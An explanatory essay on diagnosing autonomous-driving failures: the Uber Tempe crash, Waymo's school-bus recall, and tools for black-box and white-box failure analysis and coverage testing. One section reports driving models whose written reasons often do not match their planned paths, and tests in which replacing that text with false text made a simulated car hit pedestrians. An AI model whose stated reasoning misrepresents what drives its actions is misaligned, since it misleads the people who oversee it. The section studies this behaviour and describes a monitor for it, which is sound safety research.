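Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is the right diagnosis. In one work that the 2026 paper discusses, researchers reject it and attribute the failures to feedback, in which the network's small errors carry the car into situations missing from the recordings. The diagnosis affects the repair, because a network that relies on the wrong cue needs to stop using it, while one that drifts into unfamiliar situations needs examples of how to recover.

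To solve this, De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, then compared the subsets by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do. The number of subsets doubles with each additional input, so 20 inputs give about a million. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) criticises the method for this growth and proposes a different one for the inertia problem. According to the 2026 paper, nobody has shown that a fix for one version of the problem works for another. The general remedy is to keep asking an expert for the right action while the network drives, which is expensive.

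### What the log showed in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reports that the car had been travelling at 45 mph and hit her at 39 mph.

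The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph but did not brake in time to avoid hitting the woman. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away, and it was slowing because it planned to turn right at the next junction. A witness watching from outside might have wrongly guessed that the sensors missed her in the dark, or that the car was reacting to her late and too weakly.

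Uber's system was modular and had recorded its intermediate results, so NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* could reconstruct how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
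| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary and along the left lane in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated the woman as a new object each time, and never predicted that she would walk across the road into the car's lane.

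At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², the most that Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before braking in such emergencies, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software was to check the hazard while the safety driver took over. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after the pause, it would only sound a warning and slow down gradually. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

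At 45 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop, and the woman was about 24 metres away when the pause began. If the car had braked fully at that point instead of pausing, it would still have hit her, but at about 18 mph, making the crash much less severe. A system that kept the object's earlier positions might have prevented the crash.

Uber changed both parts of the software afterwards. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). A team that knew only that the car had failed to brake at night might have bought better sensors instead.

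The log records that the classification kept changing, but not why the software took a woman with a bicycle first for a vehicle and then for an unknown object. It also doesn't show a single root cause. The NTSB criticised Uber for removing the second person from its test cars, for rarely checking whether safety drivers were paying attention, and for a poor safety culture. An attentive safety driver might have prevented the crash even with the same software.

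If an end-to-end system without an obstacle list had failed in the same way, the investigators could not have built this table.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped for one, then drove around it. The car passed close to children who were getting off, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened an investigation by the regulator, NHTSA, that October. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded a series of similar violations with cameras on its buses.

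School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, thought the cars were treating a school bus like a stop sign, which is consistent with stopping briefly and then driving on. Waymo gives a different explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release that most of the fleet received in mid-September changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

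The features had existed before without causing this behaviour, so someone watching from the street would have been unlikely to guess the cause. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that by then Waymo believed its cars handled these situations better than human drivers.

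The Austin school district disagreed. It counted five more violations in November after Waymo told it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the correction, because Waymo didn't finish installing it on every car until 17 November. But the violations continued, and by mid-January the district had counted 24 in all.

In early December the district offered Waymo its car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and ran tests for four hours. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company described the exercise as joint data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed. Neither account gives the test results or explains how Waymo used the data, so the later violations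 don't show that the exercise was useless.

One of the later cases had a different kind of cause, at least in part. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

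This event would have looked much like the autumn ones to a child at the kerb. But correcting the software's priorities can't by itself prevent an employee from giving a wrong answer. Better training or a clearer camera view might help, if investigators find that either was lacking. The NTSB is also investigating a violation on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

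NHTSA had asked Waymo for more than video from the start. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, it requested the path each car had planned and the movements the car had predicted for other road users. If these didn't fully explain a car's behaviour, Waymo was to add further views of perception, planning or anything else that had influenced the decision. NHTSA also asked about the role of remote staff.

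On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced this investigation with a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) explains that the query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received "no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

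Neither statement shows whether the correction worked. Only about two months passed between the faulty release and the end of the update, but almost a year passed between the update and the query. NHTSA has kept the real totals confidential, so these figures are invented: if there had been 10 violations in those two months and 15 in the following nine months of school, most would have come after the correction, even though the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. Waymo counted citations rather than violations, and the earliest event in its own recall report did not lead to a citation.

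The later incidents could have come from the original fault, a second fault, remote staff or some combination of these. Waymo has complete access to its software and logs, so access alone doesn't guarantee that a company will find every cause on the first attempt.

### Does the cause matter if the car drives well?

A pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi has good reason to care only about whether it stops. Examiners license human drivers without knowing how their brains work, and a low crash rate over millions of miles protects people whatever produced it. One could conclude that the search for causes concerns only engineers and has no bearing on safety.

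Much of this holds for approval. If the runs are drawn at random from the conditions in which a car will operate, a series without failures puts the same upper limit on the failure probability whether the car contains controller A, B or C. An authority licensing a shuttle for streets with a 60 km/h speed limit could treat A and B as equally safe, at least for stopping behind stationary cars.

The same record does not help an authority that must decide whether the shuttle may use a motorway. The authority could order new tests at 90 km/h, and these would expose B. But a tester who knows that B always brakes at 25 metres can predict the failure without any test. Setting v²/16 equal to 25 shows that B will hit the car ahead at speeds above 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

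Knowledge of this kind is most useful when it is hard to tell which changes matter. A higher speed clearly calls for new tests, but it is less obvious that a new type of camera, or retraining with a different random seed, could change how a network responds to a blurred image. Examiners have long experience of how people drive after passing the test, but no comparable experience with a newly trained network.

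Repair depends even more directly on knowing the cause. Engineers can tell from behaviour that a system needs fixing and whether a fix worked, but confirming the fix takes a long time if they don't know what triggers the fault. Suppose a robotaxi wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 1,000. Engineers would need 30,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a correction had made this at least ten times rarer. If they know the trigger, they can reproduce the fault in simulation and check the correction in a day, although the simulation won't reveal a second fault with a different trigger.

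A company that doesn't yet know the cause of a failure can still keep its cars away from the situations where it happens. According to a recall report (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving in 2026, after problems with roadworks, until it could identify the root causes and deal with them. It started updating the software on 16 June and began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

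## How much can be explained from behaviour alone?

Testers can often find out which outside conditions lead to a failure without looking inside the software, even when they can't identify the fault in the network. They repeat a failed run, change one condition and check whether the failure disappears. If it reliably disappears, that condition was one of the causes.

### Changing one condition at a time

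Suppose a simulated car drives at 50 km/h at dusk towards a pedestrian in a dark coat standing in its lane. The car starts braking 8 metres from the pedestrian. Braking at 8 m/s², it would need 12 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h. A tester repeats the run three times, each time changing only the lighting, only the coat or only the speed.

| Light | Coat | Speed | Braking starts | Result |
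|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk | Dark | 50 km/h | 8 m | Hits the pedestrian |
| **Midday** | Dark | 50 km/h | 20 m | Stops |
| Dusk | **Pale** | 50 km/h | 20 m | Stops |
| Dusk | Dark | **30 km/h** | 11 m | Stops |

The midday run supports the claim that dusk helped cause the collision. It also rules out brakes that always respond late, because they would have responded late at midday too.

The run with the pale coat supports the same kind of claim about clothing. The car reacted to the pale coat in time, which rules out the explanation that the camera produces useless pictures at dusk. At 50 km/h, neither the dusk nor the dark coat was enough on its own to cause the collision.

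Speed was a cause too, but slowing down doesn't remove the fault. At 30 km/h the car still reacts late and avoids the pedestrian only because it needs just 4 metres to stop. Both dusk runs with the dark coat fit a car that reacts when the pedestrian is 15 metres away and takes half a second to start braking, during which it covers 7 metres at 50 km/h and 4 metres at 30 km/h. The slower run doesn't fit software that needs three seconds to recognise a dark figure first visible at 50 metres, because that software would have started braking at 25 metres.

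At least three internal explanations are still possible. The network may detect nothing beyond 15 metres because the coat barely stands out, and would then need more training pictures of dark clothing. It may detect the pedestrian much earlier but with a probability too low to trigger braking, so a lower threshold might be enough. Or it may mistake the distant figure for a shadow. All three can produce the same braking in all four runs, so the underdetermination described in the previous section remains.

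Behavioural tests also support only limited claims about causes. If the car failed in 70% of runs whatever the light, a single midday run would have a 30% chance of success, so the tester must repeat each comparison unless the simulation is fully deterministic. Changing the sun's position also changes shadows, glare and the camera's exposure, and the midday run doesn't show which of these affected the result.

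### Rules for where a system fails

Changing one condition at a time works when the tester has a failure and a few suspected causes. When there are hundreds of simulated runs with many parameters, a decision tree can summarise which conditions lead to failures. The algorithm finds the parameter and value that best separate failed runs from passed ones, splits the runs at that value, and repeats this within each group. For the braking example, it might produce the rule "sun less than 10° above the horizon, dark coat, speed above 40 km/h", with failures in 45 of the 50 runs that match it.

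Ben Abdessalem and colleagues use such trees during testing. According to *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022), an evolutionary search produces dangerous scenarios, a tree learns which regions are less safe, and the search then concentrates on those regions. At the end, engineers receive the rules that describe the unsafe regions. A related tool, DeepHyperion, instead maps a network's accuracy for pairs of features. Both methods need inputs from a simulator, because a photograph from the road doesn't come with a list of parameter values.

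Such a rule predicts failures, but the conditions in it may not cause them. The search doesn't sample scenarios evenly, so if most of its low-sun scenarios also had wet roads, the tree might split on wet roads even if low sun caused the failures. The tester can check by rerunning a failed scenario from the region with only the road changed to dry.

### A red truck and a braking threshold

ROCAS (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a tool for investigating crashes, automates this kind of comparison. It replays a crash in a simulator, then searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the crash, for example in another vehicle's speed, position or colour, or in the height of the sun. It can't change a pedestrian's clothes, so it couldn't have run the coat comparison. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025)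 does the reverse, making small changes to safe runs to turn near misses into collisions.

The tool now has two nearly identical runs, one with a crash and one without. It compares the messages that the software's modules exchanged in each run and finds the module where the runs first diverge. Finally, it restores the original surroundings and looks for a small change to that module's settings that also prevents the crash.

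In one case, the open-source driving system LAV stopped suddenly in a roundabout, which could have caused a rear-end collision. When ROCAS removed a red truck from the scene, the car drove on. One LAV network estimates the probability that the car should brake, and the car brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. With the truck in view, the estimate was about 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 also let the car drive on, while raising the car's maximum speed made no difference.

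Feng, Ye and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, whose causes earlier research had confirmed. It found an external trigger for all 12 types and a responsible setting for 10. In the other two, the software lacked a necessary function, such as a way to avoid vehicles approaching from the side or rear, so changing the settings could not prevent the accident. Comparing the messages was essential, because Baidu's Apollo has 1,114 settings and a search through all the modules found no responsible setting within 12 hours.

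Some of these results come close to a full explanation. Apollo treated any car moving slower than 0.99 metres per second as stationary, and it hit one that was moving at 0.98. Lowering the limit to 0.5 prevented the collision. An engineer can read that rule and see why it failed.

The red truck is harder to explain. Feng, Ye and colleagues attribute the braking to the truck's resemblance to a red light, but removing the truck shows only that the truck mattered. A run with a blue truck would test whether the colour mattered. The higher threshold also does not correct the network's mistake, and it could make the car ignore a real red light to which the network assigns a probability of 0.4. The changed settings did better than the originals in 200 further tests, but those tests were slight variations on the same accidents.

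ROCAS also needs the messages between modules, which makes it a grey-box tool. For an end-to-end system, it can identify the truck but not a module or setting.

### Grouping the pictures a network gets wrong

When a network fails on thousands of pictures, nobody has time to investigate them one by one. HUDD and SAFE, two tools from the University of Luxembourg, sort these pictures into groups so that an engineer can look at a few from each group to see what its pictures have in common.

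HUDD is a white-box tool. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, explain that it works backwards from the network's answer and gives each neuron a relevance score for its contribution. The distance between pictures a and b is then

d(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the scores of neuron i for the two pictures. HUDD groups pictures that are close together, does this separately for each layer, and keeps the layer with the tightest groups.

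SAFE doesn't use the tested network's internals. It passes the pictures that network got wrong through another network, already trained to recognise everyday objects, and reduces the result to 256 numbers per picture. It then groups pictures with similar numbers. Engineers can therefore use SAFE on a network from a supplier who won't let them inspect or modify it.

Attaoui and colleagues compared the tools on six networks, most of which monitor drivers. For three of the networks that used simulated pictures, the researchers could check the groups against the exact position of each head or eye. They counted a group as informative if its pictures had similar values for some feature and those values were known to be difficult, such as a head turned so far that one eye was barely visible. For the network that checks whether eyes are open, all of SAFE's groups were informative, compared with 57%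 of HUDD's. The tools' results were nearly equal for head position (90% and 88%) and the same for gaze direction (86%). SAFE's groups also covered more of the difficult values in all three cases, including 92% compared with 71% for gaze.

These measures may favour SAFE, because they reward groups of pictures that look alike. They don't test whether the network failed on every picture in a group for the same internal reason, which HUDD's relevance scores might reveal.

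Both tools also choose new training pictures that resemble the failures. The table compares accuracy after retraining on these pictures with accuracy after retraining on randomly chosen new ones.

| Task of the network | Before | Random pictures | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 96.3% |
| Head position | 44.1% | 66.3% | 68.1% | 69.6% |
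| Facial landmarks | 45.0% | 73.8% | 75.2% | 79.2% |
| Traffic signs | 81.7% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Glasses or no glasses | 84.1% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

SAFE did best on every network, although its lead over HUDD on glasses could be due to chance. For the last four networks in the table, random pictures alone produced at least 84% of SAFE's improvement. Most of the gain came from having more training data, and the groups added a few points. SAFE was also much faster. It took at most three and a half minutes, while HUDD took up to 65.

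Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) later compared 99 ways of forming the groups, with and without internal information, in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*. This time they created the failures themselves, for example with poor lighting or a wrongly adjusted camera, so they knew the causes. With the best methods, 94.3% of the pictures in a group shared the same cause on average, and the groups covered 96.7% of the causes. The single best method didn't use the tested network's internals.

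For sorting pictures, access to the network brought no clear advantage. But these researchers use "root cause" to mean a feature of the pictures, such as a turned head, not a fault in the network. An engineer still has to identify that feature by eye. When 19 doctoral students tried this with five pictures from a group, 89% of their answers were right. Even a correct answer is only a hypothesis about the cause, because pictures of turned heads may also share a shadow across the face. All these tests were at the model level, so they don't show which mistakes would affect a moving car.

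### Cars that state their reasons

Some recent driving models explain their decisions in words, which seems to offer a shortcut to understanding their behaviour. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and produces a path for the car. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a single sentence, which *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) calls a "Chain of Causation". It might say that the car should move right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane.

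However, the text is also an output of the model, which could produce a sensible sentence and a sensible path from the images without the sentence affecting the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that a path produced after a text does not necessarily result from it.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with and without written reasoning, using about 50,000 samples from real drives. Leaving out the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while leaving out the car's own motion and its navigation instructions lowered them a lot. A model with neither images nor reasoning planned at least as well as the full version. This suggests learning to write reasons did little for planning. But the study compared separately trained models, so it can't show whether a particular model uses the reasoning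 it writes.

To test whether a driving model's text affects its path, researchers replace the text and let the same model calculate the path again. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in a driving simulator in *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber. On an empty road, they repeatedly gave Alpamayo 1.5 a text about a car in its way. After 5.9 seconds, it had travelled 20 metres less than with its own text. With a text about a pedestrian, it travelled 15 metres less.

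ORION, a research model, also reacted to replacement texts, but not to their meaning. One text shortened the model's planned path by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and a text that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

When a model's text affects its driving, false text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues made Alpamayo 1.5's text describe a simulated road as clear when there was an obstacle in it. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane. Alpamayo had been trained on real footage, so the unfamiliar simulated images probably made it rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat these effect sizes as upper limits.

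Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real drives instead. They changed or deleted the text and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, since any new wording can shift the path a little. The table gives the result as a percentage of the change from blanking out the cameras. ORION's figures come from a different set of recordings.

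| Model | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Text deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | −1% | 4% | 1% | 7% |
| AutoVLA | 10% | 1% | 4% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19% | 18% | 14% | 0% |

Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to the meaning. Rewriting the decision moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres and its end point by 2.1 metres, which can matter in traffic. Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even its largest effect was a fifth of the effect of blank cameras, but blank cameras are an extreme comparison.

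Deleting the text, however, changed Alpamayo 1.5's path barely more than paraphrasing it did. A misleading text can therefore divert the car, even though the model can plan much the same path without text as with the original text. One likely reason is that the text usually repeats what the model has already extracted from the images.

Training may explain the difference between the two Alpamayo models. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the text and the path agree. According to Manalu and colleagues, the R1 version they tested hadn't been through this stage, while version 1.5 had. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a driving model directly for reasoning that a second model scores as faithful.

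Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the images, which a tester can do without access to the model. The new texts no longer mentioned the removed object, but the new paths didn't always follow the new texts. Even with unedited images, when Alpamayo 1.5's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than a coin toss. For AutoVLA, the path ended on the described side in 66 of 74 cases.

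The coin-toss result may underrate Alpamayo, because on a right-hand bend, a car that moves slightly left within its lane still ends up further to the right. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring the path against the lane. The researchers examined 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 by hand and judged a third of the texts unreliable, mostly because they described something that the images didn't support. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 didn't match the path the model produced. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these shares don't apply to ordinary driving.

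A mismatch between text and path can therefore serve as a warning, even if the text doesn't explain the driving. Yu and colleagues built a monitor to detect these mismatches automatically and found that it caught most of the unsafe ones but also raised many false alarms.

Replacing a model's text to see whether its driving changes requires access to the model. A black-box tester can only compare the text with the driving, which is less informative. When Nguyen and colleagues made that comparison, ORION's texts generally matched its driving better than Alpamayo 1.5's did. A tester with no other evidence would have trusted ORION's explanations more, even though shuffling their words barely changed its path.

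## Does looking inside the network help testers find more failures?

Access to a network's internals can help testers choose their tests as well as explain failures. They can look for inputs that activate parts of the network that earlier tests left inactive. They can also use the weights to calculate which changes to an input would bring the network closer to a mistake.

### From code coverage to neuron coverage

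Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests run. Tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails only when its input is one particular number. Random tests will almost never hit that number, but a coverage report shows that a line has never run, so the tester can work out which input would reach it. Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, because a line can work for one value and fail for another.

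Code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. When Pei and colleagues gave ten random inputs to each of 15 networks, every line of code ran. They proposed counting neurons instead:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one test input x) / (total number of neurons),

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and t is a threshold that the tester chooses. With a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs covered at most 34% of the neurons in any network, and only 2.5% to 3.9% in the three driving networks.

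Take a tiny network that should steer towards the brighter side of a picture. Its inputs are the brightness of the left half, L, and of the right half, R, each between 0 and 1. It has three hidden neurons,

h₁ = max(0, L − R), h₂ = max(0, R − L), h₃ = max(0, L + R − 1),

and its steering output is h₁ − h₂ − 2h₃, where a positive number means left.

| Picture | L | R | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
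| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 (left, correct) |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 (right, correct) |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 (right, wrong) |

With a threshold of 0, picture A covers one of the three hidden neurons, and A and B together cover all three. (With a threshold of 0.5, A and B would cover two.) The network steers correctly on both pictures, so a tester who aims for full coverage would stop after B without finding a failure. Picture C adds nothing to the coverage, yet the network steers the wrong way on it. The fault appears only when h₁ and h₃ are active together, and neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons.

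### DeepXplore and DeepTest

Pei and colleagues built neuron coverage into a tool, also called DeepXplore. It starts with a picture on which several similar networks agree and changes it step by step to increase

(the other networks' confidence in the original answer) − λ₁ × (one network's confidence in that answer) + λ₂ × (the output of an inactive neuron),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each part. The first two terms push one network to disagree with the others, and the last term pushes a new neuron to become active. To choose each change, DeepXplore calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the total rises or falls with each pixel. It may only make a picture lighter or darker, or cover parts of it with rectangles that imitate an obstruction or dirt on the lens.

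The tool uses disagreement between networks as its test oracle. If one network turns left where the others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong. This means nobody has to label the pictures, but the tool can't detect a mistake that all the networks share.

The three driving networks were versions of DAVE-2. Starting from 2,000 pictures per run, DeepXplore found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three networks. In one case, a network correctly turned left for the original picture but turned right, towards a guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

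In three trials with handwritten digits, switching on the coverage term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point but reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%, so the term doesn't explain why the tool found so many. Pei and colleagues argue that the tool was repeating the same error less often, because the new pictures differed more from the originals. That is possible, but a larger change to a picture doesn't necessarily expose a different fault.

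Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, which needs only one network, and tried it on Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three steering networks from a public competition. DeepTest alters real road pictures by changing their brightness or contrast, by blurring, shifting, stretching, slanting or rotating them, or by adding fog or rain. Its guided search combines several of these changes and keeps the combinations that activate neurons no earlier picture has activated. For one part of Chauffeur, the 100 original pictures gave 46% neuron coverage, and the guided search raised this to 88%.

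The oracle relies on the idea that a driver should steer much the same way in fog as in clear weather. DeepTest reports an error when

(human's angle − network's angle on the changed picture)² > λ × MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures and λ is a tolerance. With λ = 5, it reported 6,339 errors. Tian and colleagues checked them by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms. The total depends heavily on the tolerance. It would have been about 39,700 with λ = 1 and about 3,500 with λ = 10.

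Only 820 of the 6,339 errors came from the coverage-guided search, and almost two-thirds of the total came from adding fog to the pictures given to Rambo. The guided search also applied several distortions to the same picture, and Tian and colleagues didn't compare its results with those of random combinations. The 820 errors may therefore be due to heavier distortion rather than to coverage.

Both tools tested networks only on stored pictures, so these counts don't show how often a car would leave its lane.

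### Finer measures of coverage

*DeepGauge* (2018) argues that a single threshold, which treats a neuron as either on or off, is too coarse because neurons differ widely in their typical outputs. It proposes several finer criteria. For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into k equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If a neuron's range was 0 to 1 and k is 10, outputs of 0.62 and 0.68 fall in the same section, so they count only once. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range, and top-k coverage counts neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer.

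*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also covers adaptations of MC/DC, a strict form of code coverage that aviation standards require for the most critical software.

Surprise adequacy measures how unusual an input is for the network. The tester records the neurons' outputs for the input and calculates how far this pattern is from the patterns that the training data produced. A set of tests has high surprise coverage if its inputs cover many different distances, from small to large.

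### Does higher coverage reveal more faults?

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately raised coverage to study its effect. They used two standard attacks, which change a picture's pixels slightly to cause a mistake, and added a term that rewards spreading activity across more neurons. By varying the weight of this term, they produced 2,095 test sets with different levels of coverage. They tested eight networks, including two versions of DAVE-2.

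There were 64 possible correlations between coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded, one for each combination of two attacks, eight networks and four thresholds. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or higher), and 33 were negative. On average, 65% of attacks succeeded without the extra term and 35% succeeded with it at its highest weight.

Pictures with higher coverage also tended to look less natural. With one attack and a threshold of 0.2, the correlation between coverage and a standard measure of distance from the original pictures was 0.97 for one version of DAVE-2 and 0.78 for the other. Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran DeepXplore and DeepTest. Many of the resulting road scenes were completely white, with no visible road to steer by, but kept their original steering angles as the right answer.

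A further experiment suggests how coverage can mislead a search. Pictures of the digit 8 activated more neurons than pictures of other digits, so making other digits look like an 8 to the network was an easy way to raise coverage. Once coverage had risen by about 40%, the network classified 45% of the pictures as an 8, although only 10% of the originals were.

The experiment is somewhat unfair to coverage, because an attack with two goals will usually do worse at each than an attack with one. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call neuron coverage useless. But testers have limited time, and the results suggest that they would find more errors by searching for them directly. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had suggested that earlier tools succeeded because of this kind of direct search. DeepXplore found more disagreements without the coverage term,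 which fits that explanation.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem of competing goals by using unaltered pictures. For each network, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 pictures, and checked whether sets with higher coverage revealed more faults.

Many misclassified pictures can come from one fault, so the researchers grouped similar pictures, much as SAFE does, and counted each group as one fault. To check the grouping, they retrained a network on most of the pictures in one group, then tested it on the rest of that group and on other groups. Across ten groups, it correctly classified an average of 67% of the remaining pictures in the same group, but only 28% of the pictures in other groups.

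They compared coverage with a black-box measure called geometric diversity. A separate image-recognition network first turns each picture into a list of numbers. With these lists as the rows of a matrix V, the diversity of the set is

G = det(V × Vᵀ).

If two pictures have the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), G is 1. If the second list is instead (0.8, 0.6), which is more like the first, G is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the pictures are identical, G is 0.

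The table gives the range of correlations with the number of faults across the five sizes of test set.

| Network and pictures | Geometric diversity | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, everyday objects | 0.25 to 0.32 | −0.22 to 0.22 |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 0.26 to 0.37 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| LeNet-1, handwritten digits | 0.28 to 0.39 | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| LeNet-4, clothes | 0.26 to 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.25 |

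Diversity correlated positively with faults in all 20 cases, and the correlation was nearly always statistically significant. Neuron coverage correlated significantly with faults in only two cases, and chance alone would produce about one. The finer criteria gave inconsistent results. For LeNet-1, the correlation between neuron boundary coverage and faults was −0.30 in sets of 100 pictures and 0.32 in sets of 200, both statistically significant.

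However, diversity is only a modest guide, since even a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation (0.39² ≈ 0.15). When Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted misclassified pictures instead of groups, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the count. The comparison may also favour diversity, because the diversity scores and the groups were both based on numbers from the same image-recognition network. The researchers checked whether sets that covered more kinds of pictures automatically contained more faults, and found no sign that they did.

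Diversity also has a practical advantage, because testers can calculate it without running the network under test.

### The case for coverage

Some results are more favourable to coverage. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between neuron coverage and steering angle for Epoch, which suggests that coverage can reflect differences in behaviour, but the correlation was about −0.1 for Chauffeur and Rambo. In *NPC* (2022), neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose when test sets contained more naturally occurring errors, but not always when they contained more artificial attacks. This finding conflicts with Aghababaeyan and colleagues' results and may depend on how the researchers assembled the test sets.

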